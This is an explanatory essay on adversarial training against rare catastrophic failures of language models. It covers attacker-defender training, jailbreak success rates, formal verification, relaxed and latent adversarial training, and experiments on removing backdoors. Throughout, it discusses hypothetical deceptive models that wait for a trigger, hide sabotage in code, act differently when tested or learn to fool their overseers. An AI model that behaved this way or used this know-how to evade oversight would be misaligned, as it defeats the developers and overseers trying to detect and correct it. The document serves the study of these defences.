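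In each round, the attacker could edit one piece of text that the defender was about to read. The attacker tested drafts on the defender, revised them and submitted a final attack. It earned a reward if the attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both then learned from the result. OpenAI used about as much computation on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models, and included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training.

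In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against any earlier model in the comparison. However, GPT-Red had supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so the low rate partly reflects training against the same attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the contest, and the one recorded success turned out to be a grading error. But people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it.

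Other tests used attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training. These included all software tasks and the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, after GPT-5.6 had trained on only the weaker half. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test, though errors in the labels kept some scores below 100%. Training therefore helped against attacks left out of it, but many still worked, and Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

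These percentages give the share of deliberate attacks that succeed. Nobody knows how common such attacks will be, so the percentages are not comparable with a failure rate of one in a billion ordinary queries. They also don't cover failures that nobody thought to make the attacker's goal.

Training an attacker can also narrow the search, because once it finds an attack that works, repeating it brings more reward than looking for others. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker trained alone began with varied attacks but came to rely mostly on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. An attacker trained alongside a learning defender kept a wider range. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise treats safety training as a game in which both sides keep adapting.

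Attacks can become less varied even when the attacker trains against an improving defender. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and adding more defenders helped. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) updated the attacker and defender in turn. The defender reached a competitive level of safety and remained useful, but the attacks tended to become less varied. In terms of the first worst-case objective, the set S shrank during training, so a falling failure rate could partly reflect the attacker trying fewer kinds of attack.

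### Covering more of the language

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace many remaining failures to the training requests. A common form of adversarial training minimises

E[max L(θ, x + δ)], with x drawn from a data set and the maximum taken over small changes δ.

The attacks used in training change the numbers that represent the tokens, and the result may not correspond to any real text. The training objective takes the maximum over variations of each request, but it averages only over the requests in the data set. A model can therefore resist elaborate attacks and still answer the same harmful request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language.

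To get more varied requests, Hu and colleagues start from a harmful answer and use a diffusion language model to write requests that might lead to it. Such a model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can work backwards from an answer to a request. They generate 1,000 requests for each answer, keep the 16 most effective and train the target model to refuse them, even after small changes to them.

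They then tested Llama 3 8B with five kinds of attack on 100 harmful tasks. The table shows the share of tasks on which each attack worked.

| Training method | Four other attacks (range) | Diffusion attack | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 30–99% | 98% | 100% |
| Small changes to fixed requests | 0–13% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT, the best earlier method | 1–4% | 77% | 77% |
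| Hu and colleagues' method | 0–8% | 32% | 36% |

The large improvement in the last column comes entirely from the diffusion attack, which uses the same technique that produced the training requests. Against the other four attacks, the new method was no better overall than MixAT. The test tasks came from a different collection, so the model had not simply memorised them. Still, the result is better evidence that the model resists diffusion attacks than that it would resist a kind of attack that wasn't tested. The model also answered fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, 46%, down from 66% before training. Most of the other adversarially trained models also answered fewer of these requests.

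Hu and colleagues prove that their training objective differs from the true one by at most 2 × M × ε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the generated requests differ from those that would really lead to harmful answers. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the difference could be as large as 0.02. This bound is reasonable for an average, but the generator could meet it and still miss a one-in-a-billion failure entirely.

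Recent tests show that commercial models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judging models agreed. Among the prompts each model answered, an attack that adapted to the model's replies succeeded about 10% of the time on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12% on Fable 5.1. A single persuasive message worked 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. The study compares finished products, so it cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it shows that a newer model is not always harder to break. Such comparisons also need a reliable way to judge success, since the ranking of seven models in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*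 (2026) changed with how success was measured.

### Proving that no input fails

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof that covers every input in a set. In *Machine Learning Interpretability and Verification*, Urban explains that it appeals for high-stakes systems because trained models offer only probabilistic guarantees, which cannot ensure an acceptable failure rate in all circumstances.

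A simple way to construct such a proof is to follow ranges of values through a network. Suppose that the inputs x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and that the network computes

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), output = h1 + h2.

Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. This proves, without running the network, that none of the infinitely many inputs can produce an output above 2.

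The true maximum is 1, because h1 and h2 can't both be positive. The range method ignores this constraint, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5. The method may fail to certify a safe network, but it will never certify a dangerous one. The estimators in earlier sections can be wrong in either direction.

More precise methods keep track of such connections but require more computation. As with estimators, no known method is both fast and exact for every network. A developer might avoid this problem by training the model to satisfy the requirement with a wide enough margin that even a rough method could prove it.

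Specifying the requirement is a bigger obstacle. A verifier can check that a number stays below a limit, but to check that a model never "helps to release a pathogen", it needs a mathematical definition of that phrase. The developer could use a neural network as the detector C and try to prove that the model never triggers it. The proof would cover every input in the set, but only the catastrophes that C detects.

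### Lowering an estimated probability

Wu and Hilton propose using estimates of rare failures for training as well as for testing. If the estimate varies smoothly with the model's weights, a developer can repeatedly calculate which small change to the weights would lower it and make that change.

With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training. Suppose that a model's failures are rare outputs. In the earlier notation, the estimate is the average of w(x) × F(x), where w(x) is the weight p(x)/q(x) and F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's weights, is the average of

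w(x) × F(x) × ∇log p(x).

Outputs that are not failures contribute zero, because F(x) is zero. Training makes the failures that the search finds less likely, but if the search finds none, the gradient is zero and the model does not change. F jumps from 0 to 1 for rare inputs, so the developer needs a smoother loss, but still trains on the failing inputs that the search found.

An estimate based on activations can have a useful gradient even if no sampled input fails. In the earlier example of the Gaussian Logit Difference method, the gap between the target token's score and the highest score averaged −10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the estimate was one in 3.5 million. If training moves the average to −12 and leaves the spread unchanged, the estimate falls to about one in a billion. Every sampled input contributes to this change.

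This is why Wu and Hilton say that lowering an estimated probability generalises adversarial training, and why they remain interested in activation methods although importance sampling was more accurate in their tests. A better way to search for failures improves adversarial training, while a method that works without finding any would give developers a new kind of training.

The Alignment Research Center describes a version that also searches for the worst input distribution. The developer represents the inputs with a Gaussian distribution, adjusts its means and covariances to maximise the estimated probability of catastrophe, and then trains the model to lower that estimate. This is distributionally robust optimisation with an estimated probability in place of the average loss.

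### When training exploits the estimator

A lower estimate is only useful if the real probability falls too. Suppose the model in the last example also fails on every input that contains a certain odd string, which appears in one input in 10 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs has a 99% chance of not containing it. If training reduces the standard deviation of the ordinary gaps from 2 to 1, the estimate falls from one in 3.5 million to about 10^-23. The real probability falls only from about 4 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million, because the model still fails on inputs that contain the string.

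Training could even make the real risk worse. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each activation into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose the model fails when both parts are large and positive, and each part is large and positive on one input in 1,000, independently of the other. The estimated and real probabilities of failure are then both one in a million.

After training, each part might have a large positive value on only one input in 100,000, but the two parts might always have large values, positive or negative, on the same inputs. If their signs match half the time, the parts are still uncorrelated, and the model fails on one input in 200,000. With enough samples, the estimate would settle at one in 10 billion, which is 10,000 times lower than before training, even though the failure would be five times as common.

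The estimate doesn't penalise this outcome, though the method doesn't specifically favour it. Wu and Hilton did not train a model against their estimates, so their results don't show how often it would happen. Wu and colleagues did train a small network on a calculated estimate, and it learned, but the estimate was of an ordinary average rather than a rare failure.

Even random errors in an estimator can make a model look safer than it is when training selects for low estimates. Suppose 1,000 versions of a model each have a real failure probability of one in a billion, and the estimator is typically off by a factor of ten, equally often in each direction. The version with the lowest estimate will probably seem about 1,700 times safer than it is. Training could produce a larger error than picking the lowest of these estimates, because each step changes the model to lower the estimate, even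 where the estimate is wrong.

Errors in the detector C can be exploited in the same way. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper directly supplies its training signal, and that more capable systems are better at doing so. OpenAI had to guard against this when it trained GPT-Red to attack. For instance, it rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked the defender to translate it, which could otherwise have earned the attacker a reward without getting any new harmful information.

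Even the earlier bound that remains valid after training against C depends on the true rate at which C raises a flag. If training has made the estimated rate too low, the bound calculated from it will also be too low.

A developer could keep a second estimator out of training and use it only to check the finished model. If its errors were unrelated to those of the first estimator, it would usually reveal when the first estimate had become far too low. But if both estimators treat the same parts of an activation as independent, they could both be wrong at once. And if the developer retrained the model every time the second estimate was too high, the second estimator would become part of the training signal too.

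## Relaxed adversarial training

Adversarial training can remove a failure only if someone can produce an input that causes it. Testers don't have the prime factors of RSA-2048, so adversarial training can't fix the earlier deceptive model, which misbehaves only when its input contains those factors. But testers who knew this trigger could still easily describe the input they need as any text that contains the factors.

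Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) points out that the same difficulty arises whenever checking an input for some property is easier than producing an input that has it. The property could be a future date, or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The proof is a harder case than RSA-2048, because testers know that RSA-2048 has prime factors and therefore that a triggering input exists, whereas the Riemann hypothesis may have no proof.

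Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed in 2019, makes the adversary's job easier by letting it supply a pseudo-input instead of a concrete input. A pseudo-input is a partial description of an input, or an internal state that stands in for one. The developer penalises the model if it would misbehave on inputs that fit the description, without having to run the model on such an input.

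Christiano wants to rule out what he calls unacceptable behaviour, which is close to a catastrophe as defined earlier but depends more on what the model is trying to do. A self-driving car that crashes by mistake has behaved acceptably in this sense, unless it deliberately hides the crash. In the chemical plant example, an assistant that forgets about stale sensor readings makes an honest mistake, even though the tank bursts, but an assistant that hides the flaw on purpose behaves unacceptably. Christiano hopes that a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average would be good enough, and that acceptable behaviour isn't much harder to learn than the task itself.

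### Which descriptions to allow

Christiano sets two conditions for pseudo-inputs:

1. A good model can still behave acceptably on every pseudo-input without much difficulty.
2. If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A good model can pass if the adversary may use only concrete inputs, but then the adversary cannot find the trigger. If the adversary may use any description, it will always find one that the model fails, even if the model is perfectly good.

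"An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is admissible because it describes the text without specifying how the model will react. A good model can read the factors and continue its work. "Whatever would make the model want to kill everyone" is not admissible because it specifies the bad reaction. Every model fails on it, even one that no real input could make murderous. No change to the weights would help, so the penalty could not improve the model.

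Some descriptions fall in between. Suppose the adversary proposes "a request that convinces the assistant that nobody will ever inspect its program". This describes what the assistant believes rather than what the request says. The first condition still holds, because a good assistant would write the same program whether or not it expected an inspection. The description is also very useful to the adversary, who doesn't need to know what evidence would convince the assistant. "A request that convinces the assistant that bursting the tank would save a thousand lives" is more doubtful, since even a well-meaning assistant might act on that belief.

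A description may also fit no input. A model that would misbehave if it saw an even prime number above 2 is harmless, but an adversary could still report it. Developers could demand a proof that a matching input exists, but this would also excuse some dangerous models. For example, a model could misbehave when it sees a text whose SHA-512 hash is 512 zero bits. Such a text almost certainly exists, but nobody has proved it.

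### Splitting the probability in two

Hubinger replaces the fixed boundary between admissible and inadmissible descriptions with a probability. Write α for a description and α(x) for the statement that input x fits it. In his notation the detector C examines the model as well as the input, so C(M, x) is 1 if model M behaves unacceptably on x. He approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment as

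P(C(M, x) = 1) ≈ the maximum over α of P(α(x)) × P(C(M, x) = 1 | α(x)),

where x comes from deployment. The first factor is the probability that an input fits the description, and the second is the probability that the model misbehaves if it does.

Suppose one deployment query in a billion contains the factors of RSA-2048, and the deceptive model misbehaves on exactly these queries.

| Description α | Probability that a query fits | Probability of misbehaviour if it fits | Product |
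|---|---|---|---|
| Any query | 1 | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |
| Contains a number of more than 300 digits | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 10^-9 |
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 10^-9 | 1 | 10^-9 |
| Contains the factors and is in Welsh | 10^-12 | 1 | 10^-12 |

The first three descriptions all cover every query on which the model fails, so they give the same, correct product. They differ in how hard the second factor is to judge. Judging it for "any query" requires recognising a failure rate of one in a billion, which is the original problem, while judging it for "contains the factors" only requires recognising that the model will certainly misbehave. The adversary helps by finding a description for which the failure is this easy to recognise.

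The formula also handles the inadmissible description, "whatever would make the model want to kill everyone". For this description, the second factor is 1 by definition, even for a good model. But if almost no query would have that effect on a good model, the first factor, and therefore the penalty, is close to zero.

The maximum cannot exceed the true probability, because each product counts only the failures that fit one description. A reader of Hubinger's post worked out that the two are equal only if the best description covers every failure. If a model had a million unrelated triggers, each with a probability of 10^-15, their total probability would be 10^-9. If the adversary could describe only one trigger at a time, the maximum would be 10^-15.

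The descriptions "any query" and "a query on which the model misbehaves" both avoid this error, but with either one the adversary contributes nothing, and all the difficulty lies in estimating the probability. Hubinger accepts this but sees two reasons to keep an adversary. Developers can make it present its argument in a form that is easy to check, and they can train it by rewarding descriptions that lead to high estimates.

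A penalty of one in a billion would hardly affect training. Hubinger also mentions treating deployment as a specific set of inputs and estimating the probability that at least one will fit. If there is a 30% chance that somebody publishes the factors and the model sees them, and the model would then certainly misbehave, the penalty is 0.3.

### Who estimates the probabilities

Nobody can measure the second factor by running the model, because nobody has an input that fits the description. Hubinger has an overseer propose the description and estimate both factors. The overseer is an "amplified" version of the model, which in the simplest case is a person who can ask the model as many questions as they like.

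The overseer can treat each estimate as the price of a bet. For the second factor, Hubinger imagines a contract that pays one dollar if the model misbehaves on an input containing the factors and refunds the price if no such input ever appears. A fair price of 90 cents means a probability of 0.9.

Using the model to oversee itself looks circular, because a deceptive model could lie to the person consulting it. One of Hubinger's remedies is to build the overseer from an older version that developers already trust. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can deceive an overseer built from its earlier self. The developers could check it before then. If they found unacceptable behaviour, they could locate where it began in about ten checks by repeatedly halving the range of versions, then retrain from just before that point. This method depends on knowing the minimum number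 of steps, which nobody knows how to measure.

Apart from this circularity, the scheme has to meet four conditions:

- If the overseer estimates that the probability of unacceptable behaviour is below some limit, it really is below that limit.
- For every model above the limit, some description would convince the overseer of the danger.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
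- Training can find a good model that the overseer can confidently recognise as good.

Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical. An overseer who doesn't understand a model should be uncertain about it by default, and this uncertainty is enough to reject a bad model but also leads the overseer to reject a good one. To accept a model, the overseer needs positive evidence of what it would do on inputs that nobody can give it.

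### From actions to reasoning

That evidence has to come from inside the model. Developers could inspect a trained model with interpretability tools, reward it during training for being easy to understand, or start with a design that is easier to understand. Hubinger expects developers to need some combination of the three. The interpretability tools would have to show how the model represents the world, which facts most affect its decisions, what it would do in situations nobody can construct, and what its goal is.

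The overseer then has to judge the assistant's reasoning instead of its output. In the chemical plant example, a tester who had the triggering request could read the resulting program and look for the flaw. An overseer who has only the description "a request about a plant whose sensors restart at night" has no program to read. They have to predict from the assistant's reasoning that it would hide a flaw, and recognise that this reasoning is unacceptable.

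This can be easier than judging outputs, because a hidden flaw may be almost invisible in the finished program, while the plan to hide it could be plain to anyone able to read the assistant's reasoning. It can also be harder, because a model that is harmless now may become deceptive once it has more time to think or learns more about its situation. Hubinger counts this among the hard cases, since the overseer must rule out future plans as well as present ones. Another hard case is a model that has learned to predict the overseer's verdicts and misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it.

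Hubinger suggests that the overseer check for a single property that rules out deception altogether, instead of checking many separate descriptions. His example is myopia, which roughly means that the model's objective covers only its immediate task and not later consequences. A model with no long-term aims has no reason to behave well now in order to do harm later, so the overseer would not need to think of RSA-2048. This shortcut is attractive if the property is easy to verify, but in 2019 Hubinger offered it as a hope and had no method for verifying the property.

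The Alignment Research Center regards its estimators as the same kind of relaxation, except that a calculation from the model's weights replaces the overseer's judgement.

### Objections to the proposal

Readers raised several objections to Hubinger's post. One is that the model still has an advantage over the adversary, which is the problem that motivated the proposal. The adversary has to think up the dangerous situation in advance, while the model only has to recognise it when it arrives, which is usually easier.

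In a discussion with the reader, Hubinger pointed to the hard case of a model that becomes deceptive only after more thought or new information. Setting that case aside, the reader suggested that a model that misbehaves in a situation may already have thought of it. An adversary that can read the model's reasoning could then copy its description of the situation from the plan. This works for the model that waits for the factors, but not for a model that would behave badly in a situation it has never considered. The reader asked whether such cases might be a serious obstacle.

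The same reader pointed out that training affects which situations arise, because a released model changes what people ask it. Suppose the adversary predicts that a situation will come up and that the model will misbehave in it. Training on this prediction may make the situation less likely, which gives the adversary less reason to propose it and the developer less reason to train against it. The situation then becomes more likely again. The prediction might never settle, or might settle on a value that nobody wants.

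The reader suggested having the overseer estimate what would happen if training stopped now and the developer released the current model. This removes the loop but makes the estimate more hypothetical. Checking the model for a property such as myopia would also avoid the problem, because it doesn't require forecasting the inputs.

Another reader worried that a model trained on the overseer's verdicts would learn to look acceptable to the overseer. Training would then hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the verdicts need to be reliable only until the model becomes deceptive, and that before then it isn't trying to fool anyone. Training might still exploit accidental errors in the verdicts, but he regards this as ordinary overfitting, which he thinks developers can solve. His reply is reasonable, but it means the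 method has to prevent deception from the beginning and cannot be relied on to remove it afterwards.

Finally, some failures have no trigger to describe. A model might simply misbehave at random, and then no description is better than "any query". For this case Hubinger falls back on counting. If a model behaves acceptably in n training steps, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in m similar deployment steps is

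m / (m + n + 1).

The chance of a disaster is about one half if there are as many deployment steps as training steps, and about 1% if there are 99 times as many training steps as deployment steps. If a disaster required two separate failures instead of one, the 1% would fall to roughly 0.01%, so Hubinger sees some value in making a single failure recoverable.

### Changing the activations instead of the input

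Nobody has built the overseer that relaxed adversarial training needs, but *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes a version that developers can run on existing models. Its pseudo-input is a change to the model's activations. The adversary, called the Surgeon, runs the model on an ordinary input and alters some of these numbers partway through the computation. The model triggered by the factors must contain something like a switch that turns on when they appear in its input. The adversary doesn't need the factors if it can find and flip that switch.

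Write f for the model's early layers and g for the rest, so that the model's output on input x is g(f(x)). Latent adversarial training minimises

E[max L(g(f(x) + δ))], with the maximum over all changes δ of size at most ε.

L is the loss, and the average runs over ordinary training inputs. One update has the following steps:

1. Run the early layers on an ordinary input and record the activations f(x).
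2. Start with a small change δ and calculate how the loss depends on it. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss, and scale it back if it becomes larger than ε. Repeat this several times.
3. Keep δ fixed and calculate how the loss depends on the model's weights.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss.

For example, let s be an activation that is 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 when the model sees the factors. Suppose the later layers give a harmful answer with probability

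1 / (1 + e^−(4s − 8)).

On ordinary inputs this probability is 0.03%. Ordinary training doesn't change the weight of 4 on s, because s is 0 on those inputs and the weight has no effect on the loss. If the adversary may change s by up to 3, it raises the probability to 98%, and the loss now depends strongly on the weight. One update of moderate size lowers the weight from 4 to about 3.7 and raises the 8 to about 8.1. The same change in s then gives a probability of 95%, and further updates would reduce it much more.

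If the limit on δ is too small, the model can look safe when it isn't. Suppose training continues until the weight on s is 1 and the other number is still about 8. The adversary's largest change then produces a harmful answer only 0.7% of the time. But the real factors set s to 10, and the model would still give a harmful answer 88% of the time.

A reader of the 2022 proposal made a similar point. If the adversary can make only small changes to each activation, it might be unable to flip the switch directly. It would then have to find small changes in earlier layers that add up to a large one, which could be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could make a large change to a few activations or small changes to many. The proposal's author liked this idea and also wanted the limit to depend on how large the model's activations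 can get.

However, an adversary without limits can always make the model fail. It could make any language model write "kill" by changing the last layer, and training against this would teach the model nothing about safety. *Latent Adversarial Training* therefore bars the adversary from the last few layers and suggests letting it alter at most, say, 10% of the activations in a layer. The right limits would have to be found by experiment.

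The author also acknowledges a more basic weakness. A model could compute its decision in such a scrambled form that no simple change to the activations would trigger it. A reader noted that the training itself might push the model this way, since hiding the switch from the adversary lowers the loss just as removing it does. The author agreed that this could happen, but hopes that early deception will involve a simple switch, so that an adversary present from the start of training can find it in time. The author expects the method to fail against a model already skilled at deception.

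### What the experiments found

The 2022 proposal contained no experiments. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. In image classification, text classification and text generation, they measured whether training against changes to the activations would remove backdoors and protect against kinds of attack left out of training. Compared with adversarial training on the inputs, this training usually gave better protection against these new attacks and better performance on ordinary data.

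The adversary in that study was untargeted, meaning it tried to make the model do anything other than the right thing. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a target. The adversary looked for changes that would make a language model produce a particular harmful answer, and the model learned to refuse despite them. This protected against jailbreaks better than a strong earlier adversarial training method and used orders of magnitude less computation. It also helped remove backdoors when the researchers did not use the trigger.

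The backdoor result is the closest these experiments come to the RSA-2048 problem, because the developers trained away a response to an input they did not have. This is encouraging, but the backdoors had been planted for research, the training examples already covered that kind of harmful behaviour, and the models had no goal that keeping the backdoors would serve. The tests also measured failure rates that were large enough to count, so they provide no evidence about rates as low as one in a billion.

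Later evidence is more mixed. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that the training concentrates the difference between refusing and complying in fewer internal directions. The model became harder to attack with a refusal direction taken from another model, but it was more vulnerable than models trained in other ways when its own refusal direction was removed. This second attack requires access to the weights, but its success suggests that the training reorganised the switch between refusing and complying without getting rid of it.

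The study by Hu and colleagues in the previous section included a closely related method, which trains a model against small changes to the numbers that represent the input tokens. The resulting model resisted most attacks but usually complied with requests written by a diffusion model. Training against bounded changes to familiar requests evidently does not cover every way of asking for the same thing.

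Researchers have also changed a model's activations to test it rather than train it. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to write Python code with type hints, a harmless stylistic feature, mainly when it appeared to be in a test. They then added a direction to its activations that made it behave as though it were deployed, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had found this direction in the model before this training, so they did not need examples of the hidden behaviour.

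This is a working example of the pseudo-inputs Christiano wanted. It may be impossible to write an input that convinces the model it is in deployment, but here an internal state served the same purpose. That state would not expose the model that waits for the factors, because that model's behavior doesn't depend on whether it thinks it is in a test.

### Whether a changed activation stands for a real input

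A description such as "contains the factors" at least specifies which inputs it covers, whereas a changed activation doesn't. As with the fitted distributions in an earlier section, almost no changed activation exactly matches one that an input would produce. It might be close to an activation that a real input produces, or it might be a state that the model could never reach.

Training on unreachable states is mostly a waste of effort, because the model learns to behave well in situations that cannot occur and may become less useful as a result. Unreachable states are a more serious problem for estimating a probability. In Hubinger's formula, a failure under a changed activation is evidence about the second factor but not about the first, which is how likely deployment is to produce that state. The limit ε takes the place of the first factor, but the size of a change is a poor substitute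 for its probability, since a small change may be impossible to produce with any text, while a large one may occur once somebody publishes two prime numbers.

A developer could search for a real input that produces roughly the same activations. Finding one would confirm the failure. If the search found none, a trigger might still exist that nobody can construct, which is the problem relaxed adversarial training was meant to address.

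### Harms that the loss does not measure

The word "unforeseen" in the title of the study by Casper and colleagues refers to the attacks. The developers did not need to know how someone would cause the failure, but they still needed a loss that rises when it occurs.

A targeted adversary needs examples of the harmful behaviour. In the chemical plant example, the developers would have to write programs with hidden flaws and train the assistant not to produce them under any permitted change to its activations. If they never thought of sensor restarts, they would have to hope that training against other sabotage also weakened whatever leads the assistant to sabotage anything. That is plausible if all the sabotage comes from a single decision, but much less plausible if the assistant learned each kind separately.

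An untargeted adversary needs only examples of good programs, because any departure from them raises the loss. In principle, this covers flaws that nobody has imagined. But the adversary searches for the change that raises the loss most, and turning a 1,000-token program into gibberish raises it far more than altering the 20 tokens that control what happens after a restart. The model may therefore be trained mostly to resist producing gibberish, with very little training against sabotage.

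Hubinger's overseer would not have this limitation, since a person reading the assistant's plan could object to a kind of harm that nobody had listed. But the person would have to recognise the harm from a partial description of the plan, before the program is written or the tank bursts. Latent adversarial training runs on today's models because it replaces that judgement with a loss that a computer can calculate, but the loss covers only what its examples define.
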